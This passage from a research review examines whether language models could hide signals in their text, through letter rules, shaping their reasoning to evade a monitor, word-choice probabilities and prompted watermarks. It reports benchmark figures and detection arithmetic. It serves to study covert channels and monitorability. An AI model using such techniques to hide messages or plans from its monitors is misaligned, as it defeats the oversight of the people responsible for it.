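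Avoiding even a fairly rare letter would be enough for a one-bit signal. If a letter normally makes up 2% of text, a passage of 500 letters (about 100 words) would lack it by chance about 4 times in 100,000, again treating letters as independent. This is close to the false-alarm rate at *z* = 4. The receiver would have to know in advance which letter to look for, because checking all the rarer letters would produce many more false alarms.

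A model would also have to follow a covert rule on top of whatever the user asked for. In Vasileva's data, compliance with each rule falls gradually as rules are added, but the chance of satisfying all of them falls sharply. With eight rules, the models followed 41% of them on average and all eight in 5.7% of texts. GPT-5.5 dropped below half at seven rules. Compliance with the letter-avoidance rule barely changed, from 47% when it was the only rule to 45% with eight or more.

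She explains this by noting that 71% of the genuine violations came in the first fifth of the text, and concludes that models use the letter almost at once or not at all. But the measure records the first violation in each text. A model that ignored the rule would also use a common letter within its first few words, so early violations don't show that the model avoided the letter in the rest of the text.

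Exact length is even harder to control. In the same benchmark, Grok 4.1 never hit a required number of characters, even when that was the only rule. With eight or more rules, the average success rate across models was 4.5%. *LIFEBench* (2025) likewise found models generally unreliable at following length instructions, especially for long texts. Models do better on easier forms of counting. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o followed 81% of instructions on character count and 62% of those on the count of a specific character, but it obeyed a ban on commas every time. A comma is usually its own token or shares one with very little else, so this ban is closer to avoiding a word than to avoiding a letter.

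High scores on well-known rules may partly reflect practice. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced 58 new rules that a program could check, including rules on counting and on manipulating characters. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on them, although many leading models scored above 80% on an older benchmark with 25 familiar rules. Chatbots often write acrostics, but a private letter code would presumably be unfamiliar, so scores on the new rules may better indicate how well models could follow one.

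Training can make a model better at following rules about its text, but it may also make its answers worse. In one experiment, researchers rewarded Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, whenever a program confirmed that it had followed a rule. Its score on rules that were not in the training rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its score on school mathematics barely changed. The trained models tended to put the rule ahead of the task. This would be a serious flaw in covert signalling, because text that reads oddly invites inspection.

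### When outside software enforces the rule

Some texts follow letter rules perfectly because software kept the model from breaking them. In constrained decoding, the software removes every forbidden token before picking the next one. Grammar-based decoding does the same, using a formal grammar to determine which tokens are allowed, for example to guarantee valid JSON. Perfect compliance under these methods is no evidence that the model could follow the rule by itself.

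*Gatsby without the 'E'* (Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) used such a filter to rewrite *The Great Gatsby* without the letter *e*. Models that were only told to avoid the letter often deleted it from words, leaving misspellings. With the filter, all three models tested (T5, Llama 2 and Llama 3) produced no *e*. *Learning to Align* (2025) also steered Llama 3.1 away from chosen letters by changing only the decoding. Training alone has been less dependable. In *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023), models fine-tuned on books without *e* still used the letter occasionally.

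The Gatsby experiment is more useful for measuring how a letter rule affects the text. The best version, by Llama 3 8B, scored 0.71 for similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 is identical. Simply deleting every *e* scored 0.61. A grammar checker found about as many mistakes in the Llama 3 version as in Fitzgerald's text, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had already used the same checker to correct the output. In a wider test, they could remove any letter about as common as *u* (3.6%) or rarer with little loss of meaning, but the loss grew quickly for more common letters. A rule against one of the less common letters would therefore have little effect on the meaning of English text, if a model can follow it.

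### Does reasoning first help?

How much a scratchpad helps with letters depends on what the model writes in it. In a counting experiment by Zhang and colleagues, reasoning raised accuracy from 50.7% to 96.8% on short strings with visible letters, but lowered it from 6.4% to 2.0% on long strings with packed letters. Written steps can't recover letters that the model has already misread.

Asking models to plan or revise has so far produced small gains in writing under rules. Vasileva told Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan before writing and found no consistent improvement. A second pass, in which the model checked and revised its own text, raised the share of texts that satisfied every rule by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. These comparisons don't isolate unaided generation, because some of the models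 reason at length without being asked. Giving DeepSeek more room to write raised the number of rules it could handle.

Reasoning can even make models worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that on mathematics problems, longer reasoning and reasoning-focused training often made models worse at following the user's constraints. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports a manual review of more than 1,500 examples, in which reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Both studies cover instructions in general, so they are weak evidence about a model that uses its scratchpad to check letters.

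### Can models shape their own reasoning text?

A monitor may also read the scratchpad, and a model that can control the scratchpad's form could place a signal there or leave out words that would reveal a plan. Open models were poor at controlling the form of their reasoning in 2025. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave GPT-OSS, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and others instructions about the language, format and length of their reasoning, and even the best model complied in fewer than 25% of cases.

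In October 2026, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, looked at eight such instructions in three groups:

- adding material: a marker before each sentence, a marker after each sentence, or sentence numbers
- restyling: writing in Spanish, in capitals, or with digits in place of some letters
- suppressing material: leaving out a given word, or avoiding the first person

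OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B almost never managed to restyle their reasoning when given a plain instruction to do so. Their average compliance was 0.03 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GLM-5.2, a far larger model, reached 0.50. Earlier work cited in the paper found that models readily follow instructions like these in their final answers, so we can infer little about control over reasoning from the high acrostic scores above.

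Adding and restyling seem to be related skills, and suppression a separate one. Across twelve models, scores on the six adding and restyling tasks had an average correlation of 0.61 with each other, and scores on the two suppression tasks had a correlation of 0.74. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29, so a model that can number its sentences on request is no more likely to be able to keep a word out of its reasoning. A single "controllability" score would hide this difference, and suppression looks more relevant to concealment.

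There is weak evidence that how well a model controls its text is related to how easily a monitor can read its reasoning. On a set of physics questions, a monitor had to identify from a model's reasoning which theorems it had used. The monitor tended to do better with models that were good at adding and restyling text, and worse with models that were good at suppression. Its success had a correlation of −0.55 with the ability to leave out a word and −0.37 with the ability to avoid the first person. But the sample was only twelve models, the pattern didn't hold in every test, and leaving out the word "I" is very different from concealing a plan.

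The low scores are only partly reassuring, because five of the eight instructions apply from the first word of the reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues argue that this may lead current benchmarks to understate the control a model could exercise later on. A signal hidden in a long chain of reasoning would not need to start at the first word.

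## Can models choose words at the probabilities they are told to use?

An instruction about probability is harder to check than a letter rule, which a reader can check by looking at a single text. If a prompt asks for "big" 70% of the time and "large" 30% of the time, either word is a correct answer, so checking whether the model complied requires many repeated answers or the model's logits.

### A test with two words

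The forum post *LM Situational Awareness, Evaluation Proposal* proposed an early test of this kind, called "Violating Imitation". The prompt tells the model which model it is, then asks it to choose two random words and give each a probability of 0.5.

The post argues that a model can't pass the test by imitating people. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting human text, and where almost any word could come next, the best prediction spreads the probability over many words. No human writer, or mixture of human writers, would always choose the next word from the same two arbitrary words at even odds. To pass, the model has to treat the instruction as being about its own next-token distribution. The post connects this to the worry that a model might "play the training game", which means working out what its training rewards and producing that for its own ends. It recommends running an extended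 version of the test before deployment and holding back any model that passes.

A commenter objected that the test only checks for a good random number generator, since a person with a dictionary and a random number website could pass, and a superintelligence that preferred to answer deterministically would fail. The reply was that the random mechanism is already there, and that the test measures whether a model can follow an instruction that conflicts with its learned habit of spreading probability when it is uncertain.

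The reply is right about the mechanics. The sampling software makes the random draw, so the model only has to give two tokens equal logits, far above all the others. The split stays even at any temperature above zero, because dividing equal logits by the same number leaves them equal. The hard part is choosing a pair of words and keeping them equally likely within the computation for a single token. But the objection does apply to anyone who reads only the answers, because a model that worked out a random choice in a scratchpad would produce the same 50:50 record as one with two equal logits.

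In an informal trial of about ten runs per prompt, GPT-4 seemed unable to do the task. Ten runs can show that a model isn't sticking to two words, but they are far too few to tell a 50:50 split from 70:30. The post still predicted that models would succeed soon, because an Anthropic study had found that models above roughly 10 billion parameters could match their use of pronouns to given statistics when asked. Larger experiments since then have mostly contradicted that prediction.

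### One long reply or a thousand separate ones

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, ranging from a yes-or-no outcome with a 70% chance of yes to the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that it has no average. Each model produced 1,000 samples from each distribution in a single reply, and another 1,000 in separate calls that shared no context. A model passed if a standard statistical test found no significant difference between its samples and the requested distribution.

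In a single reply, the best model passed 6 of the 15 distributions (40%) and the median model passed one (7%). In separate calls, 10 of the 11 models passed none, and the other passed only the 70% outcome.

This is a strict standard. With 1,000 samples, a model aiming for 70% fails if it misses by about four percentage points, an error that someone sending a signal could easily tolerate. The size of the errors is more informative. When the models wrote one long list, all 11 came within 16 percentage points of the 70% target. In separate calls, seven of them missed by about 30 points, as a model would if it gave the likelier answer every time.

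Within one reply, the model can correct an imbalance in what it has already written. In separate calls, it computes essentially the same distribution each time, so the expected error for *N* samples is

$$\mathcal{E}(N) = \Delta + O(N^{-1/2}),$$

where Δ is the mismatch between the model's distribution and the target. More samples shrink the part that is due to chance but leave Δ as it was.

Self-correction has limits too. When DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 wrote lists of 50 to 2,000 values, longer lists matched the target better at first and then worse, with the error rising steadily beyond 1,000 values. A test of totals also ignores order, so a list that strictly alternates heads and tails would pass as a fair coin even though every entry after the first is predictable.

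Six of the models also had to meet targets while writing ordinary text, which is closer to what a covert signal would require. In 1,000 separate calls, each model described a person in a coat, with instructions to use seven coat colours equally often. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green. GPT-4o made 75% of the people male when the prompt asked for 49.5%. The models were also told to write exam questions with the correct answer spread evenly over positions A to D, but the open model GPT-OSS-120B put it at C 54.6% of the time and at A 4.5%. Colours and answer positions matter to the content in a way that synonyms don't, but the models missed the exact targets in their prompts by a wide margin.

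### One answer every time

The failure is clearest when the model has only two options. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 separate calls at temperature 1. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B all 200 times.

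The model therefore used the instruction, but treated it as if it named a single best answer. Another target gave 1 and 5 equal chances and ruled out 2, 3 and 4. GPT-4o never produced a forbidden number, but it never produced a 5 either, so it ignored the instruction to split its answers equally between 1 and 5.

At temperature 1, a 70:30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the two logits, but Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75. That gives B a chance of about 4 in 10 million. Temperature divides the gap, so producing a 70:30 split would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and even then B would appear only about once in 1,600 answers. Without any instruction about probabilities, the gap was 6.5, so asking for a mixture made the model more certain.

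GPT-4o did no better when it could choose freely. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

Most of these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A smaller comparison covered five others, again with 200 calls for each task.

| Model | Share of the likelier answer when told 70% | Favourite number from 1 to 100 |
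|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 42 (78% of calls) |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 73 (11%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 47 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 53 (89%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 42 (91%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 1 (33%) |

GPT-5.4 did produce a mixture, but not reliably. When the two options were the numbers 5 and 4 instead of letters, it gave the more likely one 86% of the time. So we can't assume that the newest models collapse as completely as GPT-4o did. But progress isn't uniform across companies, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was as rigid as GPT-4o.

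### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

GPT-4o could state the 70:30 distribution correctly but could not sample from it in the same setting. Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on five target distributions to see what would close this gap. The table gives the average total variation distance between the distribution of answers and the target, where 0 is a perfect match.

| What the prompt asked for or added | Distance from target |
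|---|---|
| A plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
| A report of the model's past answers and how far off they were | 0.47 |
| An apology for unclear instructions, with the target restated | 0.48 |
| The report and target, phrased as being about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| An explicit warning about collapsing onto one answer | 0.52 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| A series of steps to work through silently | 0.43 |
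| A written sampling procedure | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 answers in one reply | 0.03 |
| The probabilities themselves, from which outside software then sampled | 0.03 |

The written sampling procedure should work in principle. The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into stretches, each equal in length to one option's probability, then picks a random number and gives the option whose stretch contains it. But GPT-4o had to make up the random number. For the 70:30 target, its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, below the 0.7 cutoff, so the correct answer by its own procedure was A every time. With five unequal options, it often didn't follow the procedure, and its answer matched its own number in only 20% of cases.

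Neither of the two successful prompts made the model draw a single answer at the right probability. The lists of 20 came out in almost the same order every time, so the model was arranging a fixed set of answers to fit the proportions. With a list of one, it failed as badly as before. The last prompt left the sampling to other software.

These results are also weak evidence that the model "knows" the distribution, because the prompt had just stated it. Survey questions are a better test, since the model has to estimate how the American public answered. Over 100 questions, GPT-4o's direct estimates were an average distance of 0.22 from the real results. When it answered as 100 individual people, the distance for the combined replies was 0.46. The direct estimates evidently contain some information about public opinion that the individual answers don't reflect, although an error of 0.22 is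 still large.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, found a similar gap with coin flips. Given 100 flips made by a program, Llama 3.1 70B was good at rejecting wrong guesses about the underlying probability, but its own flips were biased towards 1. Stating the probabilities of both outcomes roughly halved the error compared with stating only the probability of a 1. The best prompt wording differed between models, and longer reasoning before the answer did not reliably help.

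### How training makes the collapse worse

A model that has only been pretrained is better at this task than the chatbot made from it. Jang and colleagues compared such pairs from three model families at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average distance from the target was larger in the chatbots, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5.

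OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, so the researchers could see at which stage the error appeared.

| OLMo 2 after | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.321 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

More training is not harmful in itself. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, mainly code, scored 0.168, slightly better than the 0.203 of the model it started from.

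The pretrained models got three worked examples in the prompt, because they don't reliably follow bare instructions, while the chatbots got none. This difference could confound the comparisons. To remove it, the researchers used the same prompt throughout a further experiment, in which they added different amounts of the weight change that turned Qwen2.5 into a chatbot to the pretrained model. The distance from the target rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that instruction training causes much of the collapse, at least in small models.

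A likely reason is that this training rewards individual answers. If one answer scores even slightly better than another, the model earns the highest average reward by giving it every time. The effect varies by target, though. The Llama 3.1 chatbot came within two percentage points of the 70:30 split, while its pretrained version missed by 15. If training can cause the problem, different training might repair it.

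### Which distributions can a prompt induce?

A model may be able to produce a distribution that it fails to produce on request. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, looked for this hidden ability by choosing a target next-token distribution over the whole vocabulary, then searching for a prompt that would bring the model's output as close to it as possible. The search used the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. One version allowed only prompts made of real tokens, while another allowed any sequence of input vectors, including ones that match no token. They tested four open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B.

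Models matched target distributions most easily when the entropy was very low or very high, and had the most difficulty in between. At the same entropy, a target was easier if a few tokens were much more probable than the rest. Distributions taken from language models were easier than random ones, even when they came from a different model than the one being tested. They remained easier after the researchers shuffled which token got which probability, so part of the advantage comes from the shape of the distribution.

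Networks with random weights showed the same difficulty in the middle range, which rules out pretraining as the cause. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the architecture or the softmax step. A model computes all its logits from one vector with far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so it can't set every logit independently. Earlier work they cite found that GPT-2 often could not give its two highest probabilities to two words that were not synonyms.

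A 70:30 split between two words has an entropy of 0.88 bits, which is at the easy end of this range, and it is probably even easier if the words are synonyms. GPT-4o's collapse therefore looks more like a product of its training than a limit on what such a network can express. A watermark that assigns every token to an arbitrary list is harder because it requires many small shifts in an arbitrary pattern. However, the study didn't test this kind of watermark directly, and a watermark only has to tilt a natural distribution, which is easier than building a random one from scratch. A prompt found by gradient search also doesn't show that the model would produce the same distribution in response to an ordinary request.

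### Three remedies and what they leave uncorrected

Researchers have tried to get better samples by having the model do some written work before it answers. In verbalized rejection sampling, the method that Xiao and colleagues introduced, an outside program flips a fair coin and gives the result to the model. The prompt also states the target distribution and explains that the coin was fair. The model decides whether to keep the result, and the program repeats this until it has enough results. The correct chance of keeping result *x* is

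$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)},$$

where *P* is the target distribution, *Q* is the distribution of the coin, and *M* is the largest value of *P*/*Q*. For a target of 70% A and 30% B, the model should keep every A and 43% of the Bs.

The model still has to make a random choice at 43%, which it does badly, but only for the half of the flips that land on B. If it keeps 33% of the Bs instead of 43%, the final share of A is 75% instead of 70%, so a ten-point error becomes a five-point one. The error would be larger if the model made the same choice every time. Rejecting every B would produce 100% A, and keeping every B would produce 50%.

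The method reduced Llama 3.1 70B's average error from about 20 percentage points to 6, measured over 101 target probabilities with 100 samples each. Even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 3 points, because 100 samples vary by chance. The method also reduced the error of three other models, in most cases by more than half.

Part of the gain depends on the outside coin. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the flips with the same proposed result every time, Llama's error was about 12 points. When they also told it to calculate the acceptance probability correctly, the error went back up to 18. With that same instruction, the full method's error stayed at about 7 points. This suggests that any benefit from the wording is fragile, and that the more dependable part of the gain comes from outside randomness, which a model writing on its own wouldn't have.

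In the String Seed of Thought method, a model writes a random-looking string and derives its choice from that, without an external source of randomness. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, found that models often converted the characters to numbers, added them and used the remainder after division to choose an option. Adding helps because the biases of the individual characters tend to cancel out. For example, if each character independently has a 60% chance of having an even code, the sum of four codes is even 50.1% of the time. Characters in a real string depend on one another, but Misaki and Akiba prove that a suitable hash function can still get nearly uniform choices from a long enough string, provided that no character is too predictable from those before it.

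They asked GPT-4o for heads 30% of the time and tails 70% of the time. Without the method, it scored exactly the same as a model that always gives one answer, which agrees with Jang and colleagues' result. With the method, its typical error was around 12 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, came as close to the target as an ordinary software random number generator. It also nearly matched the generator when choosing among up to 64 common English words, one of which had a probability of 50%. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to passing the two-word test, although the chosen word was the whole answer, not part of a passage.

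The method fails when the model can't do the arithmetic, which is common below about 8 billion parameters. It can also fail if the model takes a shortcut, such as using only the first character of its string, because any bias in that character carries over to the model's choices.

Newer models also write strings that are less random than they look. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* collected 1,000 strings from each of six models. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with the same eight characters.

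The paper's remedy is to have the model write two strings, shuffle each one, and compare them position by position. Each comparison gives 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. If the strings are independent and share the same bias, each is equally likely to have the higher code, so the only remaining bias comes from ties, which count as 0. If 4% of positions are ties, the chance of a 1 is 48%. Sixteen comparisons give a 16-digit binary number, which the model turns into a fraction between 0 and 1. The rest of the procedure is much like the one that failed with GPT-4o.

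Five models used the two-string method to sample from five continuous distributions. In 24 of the 25 cases, it came closer to the target than either a direct request or a single string. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single-string method, String Seed of Thought, which Misaki and Akiba designed for choosing among listed options, not for sampling continuous values. But the exam-question task did use listed options, and there Qwen3.5-9B put the correct answer at C 64% of the time when asked directly, 38% with one string and 25% with two.

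Models still make errors with two strings. For a uniform distribution, the largest gap between Claude Opus 4.6's cumulative distribution and the correct one fell from 0.72 with a direct request to 0.24 with one string and 0.14 with two. With 200 samples, a perfect sampler would stay below 0.096 in 95% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.5 averaged above that level for all five distributions. Most of the error was already present in the strings and the comparisons, and using strings written by a program reduced it further.

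### Easy to read but hard to hide

Models that miss the requested probabilities can still signal through word choice, because the receiver only needs the choice to depend on the message. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two probabilities, GPT-4o went from choosing A in every call to choosing B in every call. If the two instructions had stood for a hidden 0 and a hidden 1, a receiver would have read the bit correctly in all 400 calls. Each choice would have carried a full bit, compared with at most 0.12 bits from a model that followed the instructions exactly, with 70:30 for one bit value and 30:70 for the other.

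A model can't signal through a choice that doesn't change. With no instruction about probabilities, GPT-4o also answered A 200 times out of 200, so only the instruction to favour B visibly changed its answers. The answers were also single letters, and changing a letter is much easier than favouring particular words throughout a passage that also has to make sense.

Concealment suffers more, because a sender has to keep each word near its usual rate to stay hidden. Suppose a model normally chooses "big" over "large" 70% of the time. The chance of it choosing "big" twenty times in a row would then be less than one in a thousand. If the model raised its rate only to 75%, an observer who knows the usual rate would need about 1,300 such choices before the average score reached *z* = 4. Precise control over probabilities would let a model make this smaller shift instead of always choosing "big",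 but direct requests rarely produce such control.

The usual rate in this comparison is the model's own, not that of human writers, and this can work against the sender. If instruction training has already made the model write "big" nearly every time, a single "large" stands out. Without any instruction, GPT-4o's logits gave B a chance of about 1 in 670, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message.

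The variety of real conversations, like the self-correction possible in one long reply, makes concealment easier than the repeated-call experiments suggest. Jang and colleagues found that reordering and rewording survey questions raised the entropy of the model's answers from 9% of the maximum to about 35%, while changing spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. A model with a fixed preference in each context could therefore still show a normal mixture of words across thousands of different conversations. An observer who can run the same prompt many times would detect the fixed preference.

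The prompting remedies could bring a model's word rates closer to normal, but for each choice the model must write a separate string or comparison in a scratchpad that a monitor may read. The dual-seed paper also warns that an adversary who knows the prompt or has enough access to the system could predict its strings, and it advises against using them where security matters.

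## Can a prompted model watermark its own text?

A model doesn't need precise control over its probabilities to watermark its text, because the detector only checks whether the text has more green words than chance would produce. The most direct test leaves the model's weights and sampling software unchanged. Researchers describe a watermark in the prompt, ask an ordinary question, and run a separate detector on the answer.

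### An early attempt with a trained detector

*Watermarking Language Models through Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2024) used three models. The first read a user's question and wrote an instruction for marking the answer, for example by using rare words or unusual sentence structures. The second answered the question with that instruction in its prompt. The third was a classifier trained to tell marked answers from unmarked ones.

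When GPT-4o filled the first two roles, the classifier was right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the test set was only a fifth of the experiment's 400 answers, so 95% means about 76 out of 80. With Mistral 7B and 20,000 answers, accuracy was 88.8%. When Mistral wrote the instructions for other models, accuracy ranged from 81% for Gemma 7B to 100% for Llama 3 8B.

These results show that the extra instruction changed the answers, but not that the answers contained a code. A classifier can tell marked from unmarked answers by any difference, including length or tone. The unmarked answers came from the question alone, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the mark from that of a longer prompt. In the paper's example, the question is about genetic algorithms and the instruction is to work in terms such as "selection", "mutation" and "crossover", but the unmarked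 answer also contains all three.

Oddly, the classifier's accuracy rose to between 98% and 100% when Dasgupta and colleagues added text telling the model not to watermark its answer, or to ignore its earlier instructions. They count this as robustness, but it could also mean that the classifier was reacting to something other than the watermark.

### Four marks with known detectors

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models*, chose the marks in advance, so their detectors could compute a score directly without any training. They tried four:

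- **Invisible characters.** The model adds a character that doesn't show on screen after every word. The detector divides the number of these characters by the number of words.
- **Word initials.** A secret key splits the alphabet into 13 green and 13 red letters, and the model favours words that begin with green ones. The detector computes the same *z*-score as for green tokens. Its chance rate comes from how often each letter begins a word in a collection of English texts.
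- **Preferred vocabulary.** The prompt lists 2,171 green words, a random fifth of a vocabulary of 10,857 verbs, adverbs and adjectives. The detector again computes a *z*-score.
- **Sentence initials.** The first letters of successive sentences follow a random string, though the model may skip a letter that would spoil a sentence. The detector counts the single-letter changes, *d*, needed to turn the actual initials into the string. It then resamples the initials many times to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that count, and computes

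$$z = \frac{\mu - d}{\sigma}.$$

The vocabulary detector uses 20% as the share of words that would be green by chance. This is too high for running text, which is full of nouns, pronouns and other words that aren't in the vocabulary. The error doesn't affect the comparison below, because the researchers set the threshold using human answers.

For each mark, they generated 500 answers of 300 words each to questions from an online forum. The table gives the detection rate, which is the share of marked texts that score above a threshold. Since 1% of human texts also score above that threshold, a detection rate of 1% is no better than chance.

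| Mark | What the model has to control | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | One fixed addition after each word | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence initials | One letter per sentence, in order | 3.6% | 100% |
| Word initials | The first letter of many words | 0.6% | 99.0% |
| Preferred vocabulary | Word choice from a list of 2,171 | 32.0% | 93.0% |

Inserting the invisible character requires no control over wording. Both models did it easily, but any software that strips unusual characters removes the mark. The two letter marks improved most between the models, from almost nothing with GPT-4o mini to almost perfect with o3-mini. Liu, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to o3-mini's greater ability to follow instructions. But o3-mini, unlike GPT-4o mini, is also a reasoning model, which can work through a problem before it answers. The experiment doesn't show how much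 of the improvement would remain if o3-mini wrote without reasoning first.

GPT-4o mini's 32% on vocabulary may also overstate how well it followed the list. People wrote the comparison texts, and models may use more of these verbs, adverbs and adjectives than people answering questions on a forum do, even without being given the list. Unmarked answers from the same model would have been a better control.

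All the texts had the same length, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much text a receiver needs. The two *z*-scores for words should grow with the square root of the length, as the *z*-score for green tokens does. The strength of the sentence-initial test depends instead on the number of sentences. A 300-word answer might have 15 sentences, which is plenty. In a short reply, even a perfect acrostic is weak evidence of a deliberate one. Five sentences that begin with five different letters have only 120 possible orders, so a random shuffle would reproduce the string one time in 120.

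### From words to tokens

The preferred-vocabulary mark uses a prompt to imitate the green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues apply by changing the logits. A closer imitation would list tokens, many of which are only pieces of words. In a preliminary test, Liu, Zhao and colleagues took the English tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and prompted a model to favour 20% of them. The AUC was 0.596, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers also considered making chosen letters more frequent anywhere in the text, not just at the start of words, but judged this too hard for current models.

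Longer word lists also lowered detection. When the green list grew from 2,171 words to 4,342 and then 6,514, o3-mini's detection rate fell from 93% to 75% and then 69%. The paper's explanation is that a longer list is harder to follow, but part of the fall is probably statistical. The longest list covers 60% of the vocabulary, so ordinary text already contains many green words, which leaves less room for a surplus.

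### Fourteen models in 2026

In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, repeated the test on 14 newer models. Each model answered 500 questions under three marks: sentence initials, word initials and a token list. The comparison texts were answers the same model wrote without the instruction, which avoids the problem with human texts. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate for eight of the models.

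| Model | Sentence initials | Word initials | Token list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 64.2% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 54.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.2% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

Most models, including some small ones, can now easily watermark text through the first letters of sentences, which leaves nearly all of the text unconstrained. Using the first letters of words requires a steady bias throughout the text, and models vary widely in how well they do it. Only Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two Gemini 3 models exceeded 90%.

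No model could follow the token list. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best detection rate, at 12%, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest AUC, at 0.658, only slightly above the 0.596 in the preliminary test. By contrast, the detectors found both letter marks in all of Gemini 3 Pro's texts.

The token test is very demanding, however. The list is a random fifth of the English tokens, about 17,700 entries with Qwen3's vocabulary, and a model has to find useful ones among all the word fragments. A covert signal wouldn't need so many. In another experiment with o3-mini, Liu, Zhao and colleagues first had a model pick out green words that suited each document, then asked for just those words, and the detection rate was 97.4%. A sender with a short list of common words, as in the houseplant example, would have a task closer to this one than to the token test. Failure on the token list mainly shows that prompting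 can't reproduce a watermark that covers the whole vocabulary.

GPT-5.4's 54.9% on word initials is also well below the 99% of o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse, because the tests differed. Only the 2025 prompt called the letter preference the most important requirement. The comparison texts were also different, and the 2026 test ran each model at its default settings, which don't separate reasoning from unaided writing either. The rates are therefore better for comparing models within one test than for tracking progress between the two.

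### What the mark does to the writing

In the 2025 experiment, another model graded o3-mini's answers from 1 to 5. Unmarked answers averaged 4.99. The sentence-initial, vocabulary and invisible-character marks each scored 4.81, and word initials scored 4.28, with the largest loss in clarity. Human answers scored 4.24, so the grader evidently prefers the style of models, and a score near the human one doesn't mean the text reads naturally. The paper's sample answer for word initials, on slavery after the Thirteenth Amendment, contains the phrase "plantation proprietors maneuvered methods". A reader could easily notice the odd wording, but might not guess the rule.

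GPT-4o mini scored 4.98 for text quality with the word-initial instruction, higher than o3-mini, because it mostly didn't follow the instruction. A high quality score is informative only if the text also contains the watermark.

Liu, Chen and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a reference model is choosing between at each step. Under the word-initial mark, the perplexity of Gemini 3 Pro's text rose from 4.33 to 67.61, or about 4 extra bits of surprise per token. An observer with a reference model could easily detect this, even without the list of letters. The model's average quality grade fell to 3.94, the lowest of the 14 models.

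Claude Opus 4.5 made the same mark nearly as detectable, at 98.3%, with a perplexity of 7.04 and a grade of 4.92. Its perplexity was 4.07 under the token-list instruction, which left almost no mark, so marking the text still raised perplexity. But GPT-5.4's answers scored 6.75 under that same instruction, so an observer who didn't know which model wrote a text would have little reason to suspect the Opus answers on perplexity alone. This is the benchmark's most worrying result for covert signalling, because the text carries a strong bias and is still rated highly for quality. An observer who counted initials would detect the mark, because the green letters are the same throughout a reply.

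Liu, Zhao and colleagues also asked a language model whether each marked text looked watermarked. The model flagged 78% of texts marked with word initials, 55% with sentence initials and 36% with preferred vocabulary. The paper gives no matching figure for unmarked texts, so we can't tell whether the model detected the marks or would have flagged unmarked texts just as often.

### What survives rewriting

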